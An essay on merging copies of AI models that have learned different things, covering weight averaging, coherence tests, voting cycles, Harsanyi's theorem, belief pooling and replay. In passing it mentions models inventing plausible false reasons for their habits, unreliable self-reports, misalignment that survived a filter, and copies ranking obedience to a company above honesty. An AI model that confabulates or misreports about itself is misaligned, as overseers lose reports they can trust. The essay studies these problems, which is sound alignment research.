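Unlike a person, a model can be copied and live several lives at once. One copy could spend a year at a food bank, another in a clinic and a third in a court, and a developer could then merge them into a model with the experience of all three. The obvious appeal is combining their skills, but merging might also improve the model's values, since someone who has both handed out food and queued for it may judge fairness better than someone who has done only one. However, the merged model might end up with a jumble of habits from the three lives instead of one coherent set of values.

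### The case for merging minds

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) contrasts two ways of passing on knowledge in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*. A brain, or a computer that depends on the quirks of its own hardware, can pass on what it knows only by having another mimic its outputs, which is slow. Digital models can run as identical copies, so thousands of them can train on different datasets and share what they learn by averaging.

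The slow method is essentially distillation. By 2026 many developers were using it on digital copies because averaging lost too much skill. Hinton's fast method works best when the copies merge often enough that they never move far apart.

In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes each copy working out how it would like to change its weights. All the copies then change theirs "by the average of what everybody wants. Very democratic." "Wants" here refers to a weight change, not an outcome. The copies can also have unequal influence, because one whose changes are five times as large moves the average five times as far.

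The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company run by a central AI that keeps creating specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn. He thinks this could happen without averaging, if the copies sent back written summaries, shared internal representations, or had their insights edited directly into the central model's weights. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he passes on a similar suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents go out to do jobs and a "hive mind" model learns from them by distillation in batches.

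In a November 2025 interview with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, Patel argued that a model whose copies learned every job at once and combined their lessons would in effect be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever agreed that deploying such a model widely could bring rapid economic growth. He did not discuss whether the copies' values would combine as well as their skills, but later in the interview called the ability to learn human values fragile.

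These arguments are mainly about knowledge and skills, not motives. In his essay, Patel expects a firm of copies to follow "a single coherent vision", which assumes much of what a merge would have to achieve. Such unity is plausible when the copies are first made, but less so after they have spent a year in different departments.

### Doubts about minds that have diverged

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considers emulations, which are hypothetical computer models of particular human brains. Two copies of an emulation would start out identical and diverge as their experiences differed. Hanson expects some families of copies to be loyal and others to fight constantly. He also suggests that a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different, including in its values. He thinks merging distinct copies might become possible once people understood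 the brain's high-level organisation well enough to modify it substantially.

Hanson takes the same position in his later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where he writes that people will not be able to reorganise emulations usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. In a talk about the book, he says that nobody could combine one emulation's music with another's memory of a Christmas holiday. He presents this as a simplifying assumption, under which people can copy an emulation or change its speed but can't edit it.

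Merging neural networks doesn't always require understanding them. Developers combine the skills of specialized networks by averaging weights that they can't interpret. This works largely because the networks being merged share a starting point. Copies of a brain emulation would share one too, but nobody knows whether averaging would work on them.

Hanson's warning about values is harder to dismiss. Carl Shulman discusses the same worry in his work on "superorganisms", groups of emulated copies that act together. He proposes that the copies consent to be deleted after a limited time, before their values can diverge. This keeps the group's values uniform by discarding what its members learned. Hanson's book describes a similar trade-off, in which copies that last a single working day are two or three times cheaper but lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Merging is meant to keep those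 lessons, but the lessons could also make the copies' values diverge.

### What counts as one AI?

In *The Pando Problem*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks what "one AI" means. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Whether it is one organism or thousands depends on why you are asking. Similarly, "one AI" could mean a single conversation, a set of weights, a series of updated models with the same name, a character that several sets of weights can produce, or a collective of similar models.

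Merging produces one set of weights, but those weights can produce many characters. Three copies could therefore survive a merge as three characters, each brought out by different prompts. The model might then be consistent within every conversation but not across conversations. Kulveit warns that thinking of AI systems as if they were people leads us to overestimate their coherence, because a person's identity and motives are usually much more stable than a model's behaviour.

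### Four tests of coherence

Researchers can test for coherence in at least four ways, and a model could pass some of these tests and fail others.

Researchers can check whether a merged model's preferences form a cycle. A model that prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x would pay a little to swap z for y, then y for x, then x for z, ending up with z again but less money. Three options allow eight possible patterns of pairwise choices, two of which are cycles, so random choices produce a cycle 25% of the time. Ten options contain 120 sets of three, so random choices would produce 30 cycles on average. A merged model should have far fewer than that, and ideally no more than its parents.

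They can also check whether its values stay the same across contexts, even if its behaviour differs. For example, an assistant that wants to prevent the most suffering could share food equally but treat patients in order of urgency. To test for consistent values, they can keep the morally relevant facts fixed and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the format of the prompt. A model with the "split-braining" that Beam's developers looked for would fail this test.

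A third test is whether the model ranks its values consistently when they conflict. Suppose the truth would upset a user, and researchers gradually increase the harm a comforting lie would do, from a wasted afternoon to a missed diagnosis. A model that lies at first may switch to the truth, but it shouldn't switch back as the lie becomes more harmful.

Finally, the reasons the model gives should match its choices. If its stated reason for serving a family first is that they arrived first, changing the order of arrival should change its decision.

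A model that always chose the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle, but its stated reasons would probably fail the last test. A consistently cruel model could pass all four tests, so coherent values are not necessarily good.

### A majority that goes in circles

Three copies of a model can each have coherent preferences and still form a majority whose preferences are incoherent. Suppose three copies of an assistant have learned different priorities. A user asks for an opinion of a weak short story, but the company running the assistant has told it to send everyone a standard reply. The assistant can give honest criticism, offer kind encouragement, or obey the company.

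| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Honesty | Kindness | Obedience |
| Copy 2 | Kindness | Obedience | Honesty |
| Copy 3 | Obedience | Honesty | Kindness |

Copies 1 and 3 prefer honesty to kindness, copies 1 and 2 prefer kindness to obedience, and copies 2 and 3 prefer obedience to honesty. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. A merged model that followed the majority on every pair would have cyclic preferences, even though none of the three copies has them.

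Comparing the options one pair at a time does produce a winner, but the winner depends on the order, because the option left until last always wins. If honesty faces kindness first, honesty wins and then loses to obedience. If kindness faces obedience first, honesty wins overall, and if obedience faces honesty first, kindness does.

Such cycles need not be common. If three copies each ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. With an odd number of copies, a cycle is impossible if they all agree that one particular option is not the worst. Copies that began with the same values may well agree on that.

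But no voting rule avoids the problem completely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, unless one voter decides everything, any rule based only on rankings of three or more options will sometimes produce a cycle, override a unanimous preference, or let other options affect how it ranks a pair.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A rule can avoid cycles if it takes into account how strongly each copy prefers one option to another. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, such a rule must be a weighted sum. Applied to copies of a model, the conditions are:

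- Each copy has consistent preferences over gambles as well as certain outcomes. More precisely, it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function $u_i$.
- The combined preferences satisfy the same axioms, with a utility function $U$.
- If every copy is indifferent between two gambles, the combined preferences are indifferent too.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

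It follows that

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + c,$$

where the $w_i$ are fixed weights and $c$ is a constant. To see why, write down each copy's expected utility for a gamble. By the third condition, the combined utility depends only on this list of numbers. Mixing two gambles in some proportion mixes both their lists and their combined utilities in the same proportion. A function that behaves this way has to be a weighted sum plus a constant. These conditions allow negative weights. If the combined preferences must also favour any change that some copy prefers and none opposes, there is always a version with positive weights.

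To apply the theorem to the short story, suppose the copies' utilities run from 0 to 1.

| | Honesty | Kindness | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Copy 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Copy 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Sum with copy 1 counted twice | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Sum with copy 3 counted twice | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Each set of weights gives a ranking without cycles, but the top value differs. Kindness ranks first with equal weights, honesty if copy 1 counts twice, and obedience if copy 3 does. The theorem gives no reason to choose one set of weights over another. Even "equal weights" depends on deciding to scale every copy's utilities to the same range.

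The answer also depends on who counts as a party. Kulveit similarly points out that game theory's predictions depend on how we identify the players. Suppose nine copies have worked in shops and one in a hospital. Shop work has nine times as much influence as hospital work if every copy counts equally, but the same influence if every kind of life does.

These theorems cover stated preferences and preferences inferred from choices, not the averaging of weights inside a network. Giving a copy a 50% share of a weight average is different from giving its utility function a weight of 0.5, and the averaged model might not have consistent preferences. But the theorems do show that someone has to choose how much each copy's preferences count. If the developer doesn't, accidental features of training may determine this, such as the larger weight changes that probably helped refusal dominate harm grading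 in an earlier experiment.

### Different lives, different beliefs

Copies with different experiences will often disagree about probabilities, and Harsanyi's result can then fail. Suppose copy A wants to share food parcels equally and copy B wants to serve whoever came first. Someone proposes sharing equally if tomorrow's delivery arrives before noon and serving the first comer if it doesn't. The alternative is to toss a coin between the two rules. Copy A has mostly seen early deliveries and thinks there is a 90% chance of another. Copy B has mostly seen late ones and puts the chance at 10%. Both prefer the proposal because each thinks it has a 90% chance of getting the rule it wants, compared with 50% from the coin toss.

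Let $p$ be the merged model's probability of an early delivery, and let $a$ and $b$ be its utilities for sharing equally and serving the first comer. It prefers the proposal to the coin toss only if

$$pa + (1-p)b > \tfrac12(a+b), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \left(p-\tfrac12\right)(a-b) > 0.$$

The merged model therefore has to match copy A on both the forecast and the value, or copy B on both. If it takes the midpoint on either, it will be indifferent to a plan that both copies prefer. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved more general results of this kind. Under broad conditions, when the parties differ in both beliefs and values, their combined preferences can be consistent and respect every unanimous preference only if they match one party's preferences.

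Breaking the unanimity rule may be reasonable here, because the copies agree only because their forecasts conflict. Economists call this "spurious unanimity". It would be better to pool the copies' evidence before combining their values. Copies have an advantage over people here, since they started with the same beliefs. Ideal reasoners who start with the same beliefs and share all their evidence reach the same conclusions, and then Harsanyi's theorem applies again.

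Averaging beliefs differs from pooling evidence. Suppose two copies each start out 50% confident that a supplier is dishonest. Each then sees a separate piece of evidence that is nine times as likely if the supplier is dishonest as if it is honest. Both copies reach 90%, and so does their average, but the combined evidence justifies 98.8%. If both copies saw the same incident, however, 90% is correct. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know which copy saw what, and averaged weights don't provide a usable record of that.

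### Habits without memories

A merged model could keep a habit and lose the experience behind it. Suppose ten copies have each learned to check invoices after discovering a different fraud. Averaging dilutes whatever only one copy learned, so the merged model might check every invoice but recall none of the frauds.

In his talk, Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the past 20 years. In fact, a thousand copies of the plumber each did a two-hour job every day, and only one of them continued to the next day. The plumber remembers everything the continuing copies experienced and nothing from the others. Averaging all thousand copies would instead keep mainly what they all learned.

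A merged model that keeps a habit but loses the reason for it may not realise when the habit has stopped being useful, for example after a company replaces an unsafe payment system. If someone asks why it checks invoices, it may invent a plausible reason, which would fail the test that its reasons should fit its choices.

Hanson imagines a case where an emulation knowingly accepts a conclusion without learning the reasons for it. A president wants to convince a citizen of something without revealing state secrets, so copies of both enter a sealed computer "safe". The president's copy explains everything, and the only information released is whether the citizen's copy was persuaded. The citizen never learns the reasons but knows that a copy with the same judgement has heard them. Unless someone kept a record, a merged model wouldn't even know whether a copy had considered the reasons for its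 habits.

### Records, replay and reflection

Written records are the simplest way to preserve what happened to each copy. The merged model can use them to look up an episode, check whether a lesson still applies and cite its source. Patel suggests in a note to his essay on automated firms that communicating in discrete tokens could even be an advantage, because it forces AIs to compress what they know into real insights.

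A model would still relate to its records differently from how people relate to their memories. Kulveit discusses Tibetan children recognised as reincarnated lamas, who grow up hearing about what they did in earlier lives. He compares them with people with amnesia who rebuild their life stories from evidence and other people's accounts. A merged model might similarly learn from its records that one of its parent models was cheated, and accept this as part of its own history without remembering it.

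The copies' summaries may be as unreliable as the self-descriptions that Contreras tested, so a log of what each copy saw and did is safer to use than its account of what kind of assistant it has become. Reading about a lesson also may not change what the model does, especially if it has to find the right record first.

Replay puts the lessons into the weights by training the merged model on recorded episodes. A developer can replay a rare but important episode as often as needed to make up for the dilution caused by averaging. The researchers at Apple and Duke University found replay almost as effective as on-policy distillation for recovering skills.

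Replay is riskier for dispositions because someone has to decide which of two conflicting records to keep. Removing harmful answers may not be enough, since misalignment persisted despite such a filter in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

The developer could also ask the merged model to reflect on cases that its parents decided differently and find a principle that covers them all. This deals with conflicts more directly than records or replay do, but it has the least evidence behind it. Kulveit illustrates one difficulty with a small experiment in which you hold a toothpick in each hand and try to make your hands fence. You can easily stage a fight, but it is hard to have a real one because you know too much about what each hand will do. A merged model that argues both parents' cases might likewise stage the debate instead of having a real one.

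It would help to keep the parent models and let each argue its own side, but if the merged model judged the debate, it could favour whichever parent had dominated the merge. The developer would also have to check that the principle changed the merged model's behaviour in new cases, since the consistent preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured in models had no effect on those models' work.

### How different can the lives be?

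The best argument for optimism is that copies of one model inherit the same knowledge and most of the same values, so many of their disagreements may be about particular cases. Patel expects copies in the same job to learn increasingly similar things. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see something very important that all the others had missed. If he is right, most lessons will be shared by many copies, and averaging keeps shared lessons best. Frequent merging can also stop small differences from growing into opposed habits.

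Frequent merging makes the copies' lives less separate, because the others' experience soon dilutes anything unusual that one copy learns. If only one copy in a million witnesses a disaster, merging could almost erase what it learned. Copies that stay separate for longer can learn more from their particular circumstances, but what they learn may also conflict.

Some of those conflicts come from the settings the copies worked in. A copy that worked in a clinic may have learned to keep what people tell it private, while one that worked for an auditor may have learned to report what it finds. Both habits can be right where the copies learned them. A coherent merged model would need to understand why privacy matters more in one setting and disclosure in the other, so that it could decide what to do if it discovered fraud at a clinic. A split-brained model might instead report the fraud or keep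 it private depending on how the request was formatted.
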